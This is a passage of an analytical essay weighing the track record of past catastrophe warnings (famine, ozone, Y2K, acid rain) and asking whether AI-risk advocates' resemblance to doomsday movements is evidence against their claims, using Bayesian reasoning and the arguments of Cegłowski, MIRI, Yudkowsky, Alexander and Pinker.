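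The researchers searched the literature and asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest cases. Their question, quoted in Gelman (2013), *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, was about "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm" that people could avert only at considerable cost. According to *The Global Warming Alarm*, an earlier report on the project, they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to predict a human catastrophe caused by people's effect on the physical environment, and its outcome had to be known. Experts, politicians and the media must have endorsed it, and it must have come with calls for strong action.

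Green and Armstrong then assessed how accurate each forecast was and what effect any government policy had. They concluded that all 26 forecasts of harm were wrong. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases, and Green and Armstrong judged that the action caused harm in 20 of them and helped in none.

If we accept all 26 codings, Laplace's rule gives the next such alarm a 1 in 28 (3.6 percent) chance of being right, with a 95 percent upper bound of 11 percent. So even 26 failures out of 26 would not rule out the 10 percent that Mueller ridicules.

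However, Green and Armstrong's codings are hard to accept. Gelman, a statistician who had worked on radon, found that they had scored the warning about this gas as wrong in direction, as if it saved lives. Radon is radioactive and collects in houses, and most experts believe that it causes several thousand deaths from cancer a year in the United States. A reader of Gelman's post noticed that none of the 26 alarms had received the score for an accurate forecast. Green and Armstrong also list lead in petrol as a false alarm and say there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice, but few specialists would agree.

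The search probably also favoured false alarms, because people tend to use "alarm" for warnings they think were mistaken and "discovery" for those they think were right. An expert who heard the question would more easily think of a food scare than of the research on smoking and lung cancer.

In *Effects and outcomes of the global warming alarm*, Green and Armstrong (2010) predicted from their analogies that the alarm would fade, but only after governments had done much more harm. They gave no date, so it is hard to say when the forecast would have been wrong. But five years later almost every government signed the Paris Agreement to limit warming, and the issue has remained prominent since.

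Green and Armstrong's temperature forecast was more precise. In 2014 they predicted that the global average would stay within half a degree Celsius of its 2013 level for the next hundred years. The forecast had failed by 2024, when the average was about 0.6 degrees above that level in the main surface records and higher still in the satellite record they had asked people to use.

The forecasters had chosen a rule of no change because it beat a rule of steady warming when they tested both on temperatures from 1851 to 1975. At horizons of 11 to 100 years, the warming rule's errors were about eight times as large. But industry has emitted most of its carbon dioxide since 1975, so the main cause of change was much weaker during the test period.

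### Hansen and Tickner's count

Hansen and Tickner wrote the review *The precautionary principle and false alarms* for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report mostly about dangers on which governments acted too late. Critics had long claimed that acting before the evidence is complete would lead governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner searched for every case that someone had described as an example of such needless regulation, and found 88.

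They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
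| Regulation would have replaced one risk with another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

In one of the four, a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at an American army base in 1976, killing one. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and three popular theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations after about 40 million people had received them, when doctors began to suspect that the vaccine caused a rare nerve disease.

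Hansen and Tickner think it still isn't obvious that Ford was wrong to act. A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. If officials act on every 10 percent risk, nine in ten of their actions will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if their estimates are perfect.

The 88 cases were all warnings that critics had called false, so finding four false alarms among them does not mean that 5 percent of all warnings are false. Such a sample should contain an unusually high share of false alarms, so the low number is strong evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but the result does not support this because they had no count of all the warnings.

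Their definition of a false positive also kept the number low. Some researchers suspected that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, but large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out of the false positives because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the cases with a definite answer would include 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, raising the share of false alarms from 12.5 to 35 percent.

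The two studies disagree about many of the same warnings:

| Warning | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | False | Real risk |
| Acid rain | False | Real risk |
| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | False | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | False | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | False | Real risk |
| Electrical wiring and cancer | False | Undecided |
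| Mad cow disease in people | False | Undecided |

The two teams have no false alarm in common, since none of the four false positives is among the 26 alarms. The 88 cases also include global warming itself, which Hansen and Tickner class as a real risk. If we recode only the first five rows of the table as correct warnings, the chance that the next alarm added to the list of 26 is right rises from 3.6 to 21 percent under Laplace's rule.

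Both teams relied on the American government's ten-year research programme on acid rain, yet they reached opposite verdicts. Green and Armstrong, who asked whether the harm was as great as people had feared, emphasise that the programme found little damage to the environment and none to people. Hansen and Tickner, who asked whether there was any harm, emphasise that it found damage to some sensitive mountain forests. A review that counts a risk as real if there was any harm will find few false alarms, while one that requires the harm to be as great as people feared will find many.

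### *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*

Individual warnings help show what a score would have to take into account. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

Terrible famines struck some countries in the 1970s, but they killed a small fraction of the number of people Ehrlich predicted, and the world's death rate fell. Food production grew faster than the population, largely because farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser. Governments also promoted birth control, partly because of fears like Ehrlich's.

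Ehrlich's forecast failed, and his warning deserves little of the credit for the harm not occurring. His defenders could say that people averted the disaster, but he had written that it was too late to prevent a large rise in the death rate. Plant breeders had also begun their work decades before his book appeared, and Mexican wheat was already spreading through India and Pakistan by then.

*The Limits to Growth*, published four years later, used a computer model called World3 to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the main scenario, growth continued into the twenty-first century and then collapsed. The book concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued.

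Palladium argues that the book has already failed, because food, metals and fuels are more abundant than they were in 1972. This is good evidence against the assumptions about resources. Green and Armstrong add that modest changes to the assumptions make the model's forecasts optimistic, and that the Club of Rome, which had sponsored the work, withdrew the original forecasts in 1976. But the hundred-year period does not end until 2072, so the case should not have been among the 26 under the rule that an outcome must be known.

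Palladium says that the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem. It also says that the necessary filters and treatment plants were fairly expensive and that most wealthy countries made them compulsory during the 1970s. If so, the forecast of a poisoned world was partly correct about what would have happened without those laws. It is unclear how bad pollution would have become, since people would probably have acted against choking air even without a book to warn them.

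### The year 2000 problem and the ozone layer

Programmers in the early decades of computing often stored years as two digits to save space. By the 1990s, engineers were warning that many systems would read the year 2000 as 1900 and fail or produce wrong results. Popular writers went much further in books such as *Time Bomb 2000* and *The Millennium Meltdown*, and some people expected society to collapse.

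Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and much of the public decided that the problem had been a hoax. *On AI Doom* reports estimates that companies and governments spent between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs, without which many systems would have failed. The engineers were right about the fault, but the prediction of collapse was probably wrong, since separate failures in payroll or billing systems would have been costly without bringing down society.

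Italy and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. However, they depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The comparison lowers estimates of how much harm the repairs prevented, but it can't show that they prevented none.

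The evidence on the ozone warning is much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and more people would get skin cancer. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs, and later to end it.

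Green and Armstrong treat the warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer as a false alarm. They say that scientists understand the chemistry poorly and that the sea produces 400 times as much chlorine as CFCs did at their peak. But rain washes nearly all of the chlorine from sea salt out of the lower atmosphere, while CFCs do not dissolve and survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. Research aircraft measured reactive chlorine inside the ozone hole and found that ozone fell where the chlorine rose. After countries stopped producing CFCs, chlorine levels slowly declined and the ozone layer began to recover.

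The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), citing the United Nations Environment Programme, puts the benefits of acting at 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. Those numbers come from a model of what would have happened without action, which nobody could observe. The conclusion that acting prevented serious harm is much more secure, because scientists had measured each of the main causal steps and some damage had already occurred.

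### Why averted harms are hard to score

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. When people act and the harm does not come, the outcome alone cannot show whether the action prevented it or the alarm was false.

Counting the warnings that came true will make real dangers look rarer than they are, because people prevent some of the disasters they are warned about. Suppose that people issue 100 warnings, of which 40 concern real dangers, and that they act to prevent disaster in 30 of those cases. Only ten disasters happen, so a historian who counts them will conclude that 10 percent of the warnings were right, when 40 percent were.

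The historian might try to correct for this by leaving out every case in which people acted. Of the 50 warnings that remain, 10 came true, or 20 percent. That is still only half the correct rate, because people in this example act more often when a danger is real. The better they are at recognising real dangers, the smaller the share of ignored warnings that come true.

To explain why nuclear war never came, Mueller quotes with approval a newspaper editorial arguing that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint prevented the war, some of the people on his list may have been right about the danger and wrong only about whether anyone would do something about it. *On AI Doom* gives much of the credit to the diplomats who limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and adds that the world still came close to war a couple of times.

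The opposite mistake is to excuse every failed prediction by saying that the warning prevented the disaster, since anyone whose prediction fails can say this. The claim needs evidence other than the outcome, such as measurements of the cause, harm that had begun before people acted, or worse results in places that did less. The ozone warning has the first two kinds of evidence. For the Y2K warning, there is good evidence of the fault but mixed evidence about how much damage it would have done. There is very little evidence of this kind that warnings prevented the famine Ehrlich predicted.

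The wording of a warning also affects whether we can test it. If someone warns that harm will come unless people act, and people do act, the warning remains untested. A warning that nothing can stop the harm is wrong if the harm does not come. Morgenthau and Ehrlich gave warnings of this unconditional kind, so we can count them as failures without knowing how dangerous the world was. Most people who warn about AI now give conditional warnings, since they are asking companies and governments to change course.

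### Warnings that people ignored

Lists of false alarms leave out the warnings that people should have heeded. Public health doctors objected to lead in petrol in the 1920s, after workers who made the additive died of poisoning. Companies still sold leaded petrol for cars somewhere in the world until 2021, and it damaged the brains of children in many countries. The European Environment Agency's report "Late lessons from early warnings" has a chapter on leaded petrol.

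Smoking killed far more people, about 100 million in the twentieth century. By 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States had linked it to lung cancer, but cigarette companies disputed the evidence for decades and world sales kept growing. Hansen and Tickner suggest that such campaigns may explain why so many real risks ended up on lists of false alarms. Some companies recruited respected scientists to deny that their products were dangerous, whether or not they were.

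Pandemics are a more recent example. Experts had warned for decades that one was likely. *On AI Doom* reports that in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks and would need an estimated 3.5 billion in a serious outbreak. Buying the rest would have cost about $2 billion. Officials in charge of the national stockpile asked for half that, mostly to buy vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, and Congress gave them $700 million. A few months later Covid-19 began to spread.

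These cases are as carefully picked as Mueller's. They show that a person can compile a convincing list for either side, not that most warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's first report on early warnings, in 2001, consisted entirely of real dangers on which people had failed to act. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Someone who read only that report would get the opposite impression from Mueller's readers.

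### How bad the harm was and who gave the warning

The success rate of past warnings also depends on how much harm counts as success. Six of the warnings discussed above show how the verdicts change:

| Warning | Humanity or civilisation ends | At least a million deaths | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next European war (1932) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Famine in the 1970s | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ozone layer | No | No | Some |
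| The year 2000 problem | No | No | No |
| Smoking | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the six warnings came true at the highest threshold, four did at the middle one, and five did at least partly at the lowest. For warnings of extinction, the result at the highest threshold could hardly have been different, since only survivors can record it. The six are not a random sample, so these proportions do not estimate how often such warnings come true.

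Mueller begins with the warning in the first row. Palladium quotes more of it, from a 1932 speech in which the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war began seven years later. Bombers destroyed large parts of many cities, and the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, but civilisation recovered. Baldwin was right that a terrible war was coming but wrong that it would end European civilisation. A critic of extinction claims can fairly count his warning as a failure, but people in 1932 still had good reason to worry.

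A low threshold can also give forecasters too much credit. Famines killed more than a million people in most decades of the twentieth century, so the "yes" in the second row credits Ehrlich with a prediction anyone could have made. A low threshold would also credit warnings about mad cow disease, because the danger was real: scientists now generally accept that people caught the disease from infected beef. But Green and Armstrong cite forecasts that it would kill 10 million people by 2010, and suspected deaths never exceeded 28 in a year, so the forecasts were too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

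A warning can be scored fairly only against the threshold it set. The researchers who linked smoking to cancer never said that smoking would end civilisation, so their warning doesn't belong in the first column. Removing every such case leaves a much shorter record of extinction claims than Mueller's list suggests.

The list of past warnings is shorter still if only experts' warnings count. *Memetic Judo #1* lists replies to people who dismiss AI risk as doomsday prophecy. In it, contributor Will Petillo points out that most predictions of doom have come from religious believers and that only a small minority had wide support among scientists. Of the four he considers that did, he judges that overpopulation was a false alarm, that the ozone hole and nuclear war were real dangers averted by cooperation, and that climate change is probably real and mostly averted. By his count, the success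 rate is three in four, compared with zero for critics who include religious predictions.

Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his judgements are subjective. He also judges the warnings generously. Losing the ozone layer would have been very harmful, but few scientists thought it would kill everyone. The claim that a nuclear war would have killed everyone is unconfirmed, because the war never happened. Still, his tally shows that scientists need not have a bad record just because prophets do.

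The boundary between the groups is not always clear. Ehrlich was a respected biologist, but his expertise was in butterflies, not farming. In 1970 Kenneth Watt, also a scientist, said that if current trends continued the world would be 11 degrees Fahrenheit colder by 2000. Most research papers from the 1970s that predicted a change in climate predicted warming, though critics often cite statements like Watt's as proof that scientists once predicted an ice age. Counting what individual scientists said will turn up many more failures than counting only what most specialists in a field believed.

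*On AI Doom* looks for earlier cases in which many experts feared for a long time that a technology would end humanity. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but they did not expect extinction and resumed work under safety rules the next year. Frightened members of the public telephoned the laboratory that ran the Large Hadron Collider, but most physicists were unconcerned. Some people believe that global warming will kill everyone, but experts generally do not. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons are a close match.

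A forecaster can learn almost nothing about the next case from a class with one member. Laplace's rule would give a second such warning a one in three chance of coming true, but that figure mostly reflects the rule's built-in assumption. To get a longer record, a forecaster must include warnings with less expert support, which tends to lower the success rate, or warnings of smaller harms, which tends to raise it.

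## Whether resembling a failed movement counts against a claim

Many people who dismiss warnings about AI do so because the people giving them resemble doomsday sects, not because they have counted how past warnings turned out. Whether this resemblance is a good reason for disbelief depends on how often people who turned out to be right also resembled such sects.

### Visitors in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski addressed this question in a talk in Zagreb, which he published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes at the front door who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour of questions, you can't find a flaw in their case, but they also wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski advises trusting these signs over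 the argument. He treats any brilliant reason the visitors give for ignoring how they look as more of the same argument.

He calls this taking the outside view. It is a loose use of the phrase, since he doesn't count past cases and relies on a general sense of what a cult looks like. Spelled out, the resemblance argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who warn about AI resemble the members of apocalyptic movements.
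2. The claims of such movements have nearly always been false.
3. An argument that nobody can refute doesn't make these people an exception, because clever people can argue convincingly for false claims.
4. Their claim is therefore probably false, even if nobody can find the mistake in it.

For the first premise, Cegłowski says that superintelligent AI has the attributes of God, that believers feel they must act at once, and that they need money. He also counts four ways in which AI is supposed to make people immortal. For the second, he relies on his listeners' experience. For the third, he describes driving home at night through Vermont forests in his twenties, listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says stories about AI give him the same feeling.

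Before turning to appearances, Cegłowski gave eleven objections to the argument itself, such as that intelligence may not be a single quantity that anyone can maximise. He had begun with an apocalyptic fear that scientists took seriously, which was that the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI, which may be why people turn to appearances instead.

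Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk in 2026, when several writers were making similar comparisons.

### Recht's version

Recht, who compared charts of AI progress with the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*, also has a theory of why people believe in AI doom. He calls the people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area a "millenarian death cult" (millenarians expect a sudden and total transformation of the world). In his account, people overwhelmed by social anxieties often band together and read the troubles of their time as signs of the end.

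This adds a cause to Cegłowski's list of likenesses. If anxiety produces prophecies of doom whether or not doom is coming, such a prophecy is no evidence that it is coming. But Recht concludes that scenarios such as "AI 2027" are "design documents, not forecasts". He says the big AI companies want to build a machine god that will rule the Earth, either by killing people or by keeping them as pets, and that this should scare us. That can't be an argument that the danger is imaginary, since the companies might succeed.

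*Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) has the same difficulty. Kahn treats technology leaders' forecasts, such as Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, as religious visions. But he also says that the industry is pressing its end-times story on everyone else and partly making it come true. To the extent that the industry is fulfilling its own prophecy, the prophecy's religious character is no reason to expect it to fail.

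### Three different conclusions

Someone who notices the resemblance might conclude that the claim is probably false, that it isn't worth examining, or that believing it does harm. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

Whether a claim is worth examining depends on how much work it would take to check, how likely checking is to change one's mind, and what one could do about the answer. A programmer with a free evening may reasonably ignore an argument that specialists have discussed for years, but a government can pay people to check it, and may have reason to do so even if the claim is probably false. The physicists of 1945 thought a nuclear explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they still did the calculation.

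Most of Cegłowski's outside arguments concern harm. He introduces them as being about the effect of "AI obsession" on "our industry and culture", and asks what kind of person the belief turns someone into:

| Argument | What troubles Cegłowski | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | With trillions of future lives at stake, poverty and malaria seem unimportant | Harm |
| Megalomania | People try to take over the world before AI can | Harm |
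| Transhuman voodoo | The belief brings others with it, such as uploading minds | Falsity |
| Religion 2.0 | The belief appeals to religious instincts | Falsity |
| Comic-book ethics | A few rich men think they are heroes | Harm |
| Simulation fever | Believers decide that the world is a simulation and lose their grip on reality | Harm |
| Data hunger | Companies collect ever more data about people | Harm |
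| String theory for programmers | Nobody can test the ideas by experiment | Falsity |
| Incentivising crazy | Outlandish ideas earn credit among enthusiasts | Falsity |
| AI cosplay | Believers manipulate people as they imagine an AI would | Harm |

Six of the ten could be correct without making the danger from AI any less likely, since people can behave badly because of a true belief. In a 2017 reply to the talk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, notes that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they liked the temperament of a nuclear pioneer such as Leo Szilard.

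The harm also depends partly on whether the belief is true. Neglecting malaria to prevent a catastrophe would be a terrible waste if the catastrophe were imaginary, but might not be if it were real. A critic who wants to show that the belief does more harm than good therefore needs an independent reason to think the danger is small.

MIRI has answers to the other four arguments. People who hold one belief about AI, nanotechnology or space travel often hold the others, but they can accept one and reject the rest. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and we have to look at the arguments and results to tell which of them can. MIRI grants that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is a huge problem, and says it tries to state its ideas precisely enough for others to find the errors. It also denies that the wildest ideas attract the most research. These replies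 show that the resemblance doesn't prove the claim false. It is still evidence against the claim, though possibly weak, and its strength has to be judged separately.

### How much a social trait can show

Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. Take some trait of a movement, such as an urgent appeal for money, and call a group "true-claim" if its main prediction comes true and "false-claim" if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is:

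share of true-claim groups with the trait / share of false-claim groups with the trait

Suppose that 90 percent of groups with false claims have the trait and 60 percent of groups with true claims do. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or 2/3. A listener who gave the claim a 10 percent chance beforehand had odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying these by 2/3 gives 2 to 27, a probability of about 7 percent. Counting groups gives the same result. Of 1,000 groups, 100 have true claims, and 60 of those have the trait. Of the 900 with false claims, 810 have it. So 60 of the 870 groups with the trait, or about 7 percent, have true claims.

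The trait lowers the probability only slightly, from 10 to 7 percent, even though nine in ten groups with false claims have it. A critic who lists many failed sects that were urgent and short of money gives evidence only for the 90 percent figure. The ratio depends equally on how common the trait is among people who were right, and collecting more failed sects gives no information about that.

To dismiss a claim, the critic needs a much rarer trait among true-claim groups. The table assumes the same 10 percent starting point, and again that 90 percent of false-claim groups have the trait:

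| Probability after noticing the trait | Likelihood ratio needed | Share of true-claim groups with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.67 | 60% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.8% |

Reaching 1 percent requires a ratio of 1 to 11. To be confident that no more than 8 percent of groups with true claims have the trait, someone would have to examine about 36 groups whose warnings came true and find the trait in none of them. No such set of groups can exist for warnings of human extinction.

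Several weak signs might add up to a strong one if they are independent. Five independent traits, each with a ratio of 2/3, would lower the probability from 10 to about 1.4 percent. But the signs of a cult tend to occur together. A group that lives in a remote compound is more likely than most to dress and speak alike, so someone who already knows about the compound learns less from the matching clothes.

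Some traits are also nearly useless as evidence because they follow from the content of the claim. Anyone who believes a disaster is close will urge quick action and look for money, whether the belief is right or wrong. MIRI makes a similar point about extreme predictions, noting that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to include a few. Wearing robes and speaking in unison are more informative because the arrival of a UFO gives nobody a reason to do either. Cegłowski's story is persuasive partly because his visitors do both. Most of what he then says about AI believers, such as their urgency and their talk of a godlike being, follows from what they believe.

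The story also relies on the UFO being improbable to begin with. Most people would disbelieve the same prediction from visitors in business suits. If the people in robes said instead that the bridge down the road had collapsed, a sensible driver would take another route or at least slow down.

MIRI objects more generally that people can use outside-view arguments against correct but unusual claims as easily as against false ones. If Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a critic could have answered that almost nobody in history could credibly say so. MIRI also imagines someone betting against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed themselves able to fly.

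These are selected examples, like the story of Rutherford and atomic power. A person who bet against everyone claiming to have built a flying machine would have won nearly every time, and the one loss would not show that the method was bad. MIRI's better point concerns the consequences of that loss. When experiments are easy to run, a sceptic can wait for a successful flight and then admit the mistake, but a sceptic about extinction can't. This is a reason to examine the argument even at a low probability, though the probability stays low until the examination gives a reason to raise it.

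### Whether a good argument makes appearances irrelevant

MIRI accepts that people should lower their estimate when an idea seems "weird or crankish", but holds that this impression loses most of its value as evidence once they have heard the argument. Suppose one apparent crank predicts that UFOs will land in Greenland within a hundred years and has no good reasons, while another predicts human-level AI in the same period and has good ones. A listener who has heard both no longer needs to give much weight to how they looked. MIRI adds that the appearances are quite good anyway, and names prominent AI researchers who take the problem seriously.

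The idea comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record each make a surprising statement about rocks. Without other information, a listener might give the geologist's statement a 90 percent chance of being true and the boy's 10 percent. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, and their references check out. The geologist now has at most a small advantage. But if two people with equal credentials give a good argument and a bad one, the listener should still favor the good argument after learning their credentials.

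Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9 percent chance of a slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, he says, the truth of a claim affects what experts believe by way of the arguments they find for it:

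P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning applies to a movement's appearance, as the earlier numbers show. Suppose that 80 percent of true-claim groups and 20 percent of false-claim groups have a good argument. Every group with a bad argument has the suspicious trait, and so does half of those with a good one. This gives the same totals as before, 60 percent of true-claim groups and 90 percent of false-claim groups:

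| Out of 1,000 groups | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument, with the trait | 40 | 90 |
| Good argument, without the trait | 40 | 90 |
| Bad argument, with the trait | 20 | 720 |

A listener who knows that a group's argument is good should give its claim a 31 percent chance (80 in 260). The chance is the same (40 in 130) for groups that also have the trait. The trait lowered the estimate only because it suggested a bad argument, so it doesn't change the estimate once the listener has checked the argument.

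This result holds only if the trait is equally common among right and wrong groups whose arguments are equally good, and it may not be. Yudkowsky concedes that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence that the argument left out. Similarly, if a movement drives away its critics, its published argument may have no visible flaw because the people who could have supplied the counterevidence have left. A listener who has read the argument should still count the loss of critics against the movement, but has little reason to count the fact that its members wear robes.

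Yudkowsky also requires that listeners know enough to follow the argument, a condition that matters more for most of them. Without that knowledge, he says, the technical cases are "just impressive noises".

### People who can't tell which arguments are good

Cegłowski's talk drew on Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. Alexander writes that when he was young, he read books that rewrote ancient history, including one by Immanuel Velikovsky that seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several rounds.

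Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. One thought the story of Noah's flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another of a change in the Earth's orbit, and others of a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. All of them seemed to have proved their case, but they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones, being convinced had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that an argument was true. He decided to keep his prior and accept what professors of archaeology said.

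A listener who finds every argument good learns nothing from hearing one, and so hasn't screened off the trait. In the example with 1,000 groups, the trait is then the only evidence, and it lowers the estimate from 10 to 7 percent, just as it did before the example included arguments.

Many people are somewhere in between. Suppose a listener correctly judges three-quarters of the good arguments and three-quarters of the bad ones, whatever the group looks like. After hearing an argument that seems good, this listener should give the claim a 17 percent probability, or 12 percent if the group also has the trait. The better people can judge arguments, the less they gain from considering appearances, but even in this simple case only a perfect judge could ignore appearances completely.

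MIRI is therefore right about people who can check the steps. A machine-learning researcher who reads a claim about how training shapes an AI system's goals can look for the error, propose an experiment, or ask a colleague who disagrees, so the likeness to a sect adds very little evidence. Cegłowski's advice suits a listener like the one in his story, who can't find the flaw in anything. The same person can be in both positions. A biologist may be able to judge whether an AI could help make a dangerous virus but not whether an argument about the goals of future machines is sound.

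People can also misjudge which position they are in. Alexander suspects that a very clever engineer may never have lost an argument badly enough to become cautious, and so may accept a terrible conclusion because the case for it seems good. He tested himself by reading several incompatible theories and noticing whether each convinced him. Someone unsure about AI could read the best cases for and against the danger. If each seems unanswerable until they read the other, their feeling of being convinced is poor evidence.

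Keeping one's prior doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the claim, because it depends on where the prior comes from. Alexander could defer to specialists in ancient history, who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers don't agree that the danger from AI is imaginary. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Cegłowski could reply that this idea misleads very clever people in particular. But a listener who distrusts both the argument and the specialists can only base a prior on a reference class, and none of the classes in the earlier sections gives a reliable number.

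Alexander thinks that for most people, most of the time, refusing to take strange ideas seriously is the right policy. He also values the few who do take them seriously. They are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong.

### When origins are evidence

People who face the resemblance argument often call it an ad hominem (an attack on the speaker instead of the argument) or a genetic fallacy (judging a belief only by where it came from), and each charge is sometimes right.

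The philosopher Maarten Boudry concludes in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) that a belief's origin becomes irrelevant only when there is a solid independent case for it. He begins with Nazi Germany, the first country to ban smoking in public places, a fact the tobacco industry later used against similar bans elsewhere. This history was irrelevant because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found it without the Nazis. But if a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you would be right to take his suspicion less seriously, because his word was the only evidence.

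Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with an example of a reliable source. People who can't analyse a chess position still trust a move that the computer Deep Blue recommends, because they understand how the program searches for moves. If a belief can gain support from its origin in this way, it can also lose that support when the origin turns out to be unreliable.

Removing the support for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. A belief based on the ball's answer is unjustified, but the answer is right half the time. Klement argues that we can infer that a belief is false from its origin only if it came from an "anti-reliable" process, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

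This limits what Recht's explanation could show even if it were correct. Suppose a listener gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance, then learns that many intelligent people expect it and moves to 6 percent. Later the listener discovers that social anxiety would have made them expect it whether or not it was coming. Their belief is then no evidence, so the estimate should return to 2 percent but not fall below it. To justify a lower estimate, Recht would need to show that such people are less likely to expect a catastrophe when one is coming than when one isn't.

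An explanation of where a belief came from can also be tested. Some critics say that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to get rules that keep out competitors, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls this talk a story imposed by the industry. If profit produced the belief, people who don't profit should hold it less often. Alexander answers that many academics share the fear, that some employees gave up large sums when they left to warn the public, and that the head of Anthropic was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. This is good evidence against profit as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against Recht's theory, because academics can be anxious too.

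The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026 was partly about when criticism becomes a personal attack. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) denied calling Alexander names and replied that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Pinker stood by his view that most of the AI scenarios are preposterous. That view needs reasons, but it is not an ad hominem. It would be an ad hominem to say that people believe a scenario because they are male, unless the critic can show that men are worse at this kind of prediction and that the listener has nothing better to go on. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), answered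 Pinker's arguments first and dealt with the personal complaint separately.

Criticism of a group's reasoning is more useful than criticism of its way of life. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who fear AI start from a few assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one doubtful assumption after another. Although this criticism is aimed at a community, readers can check it by examining the chain. Once they have done so, the community's habits matter much less, whether or not they found a doubtful step.

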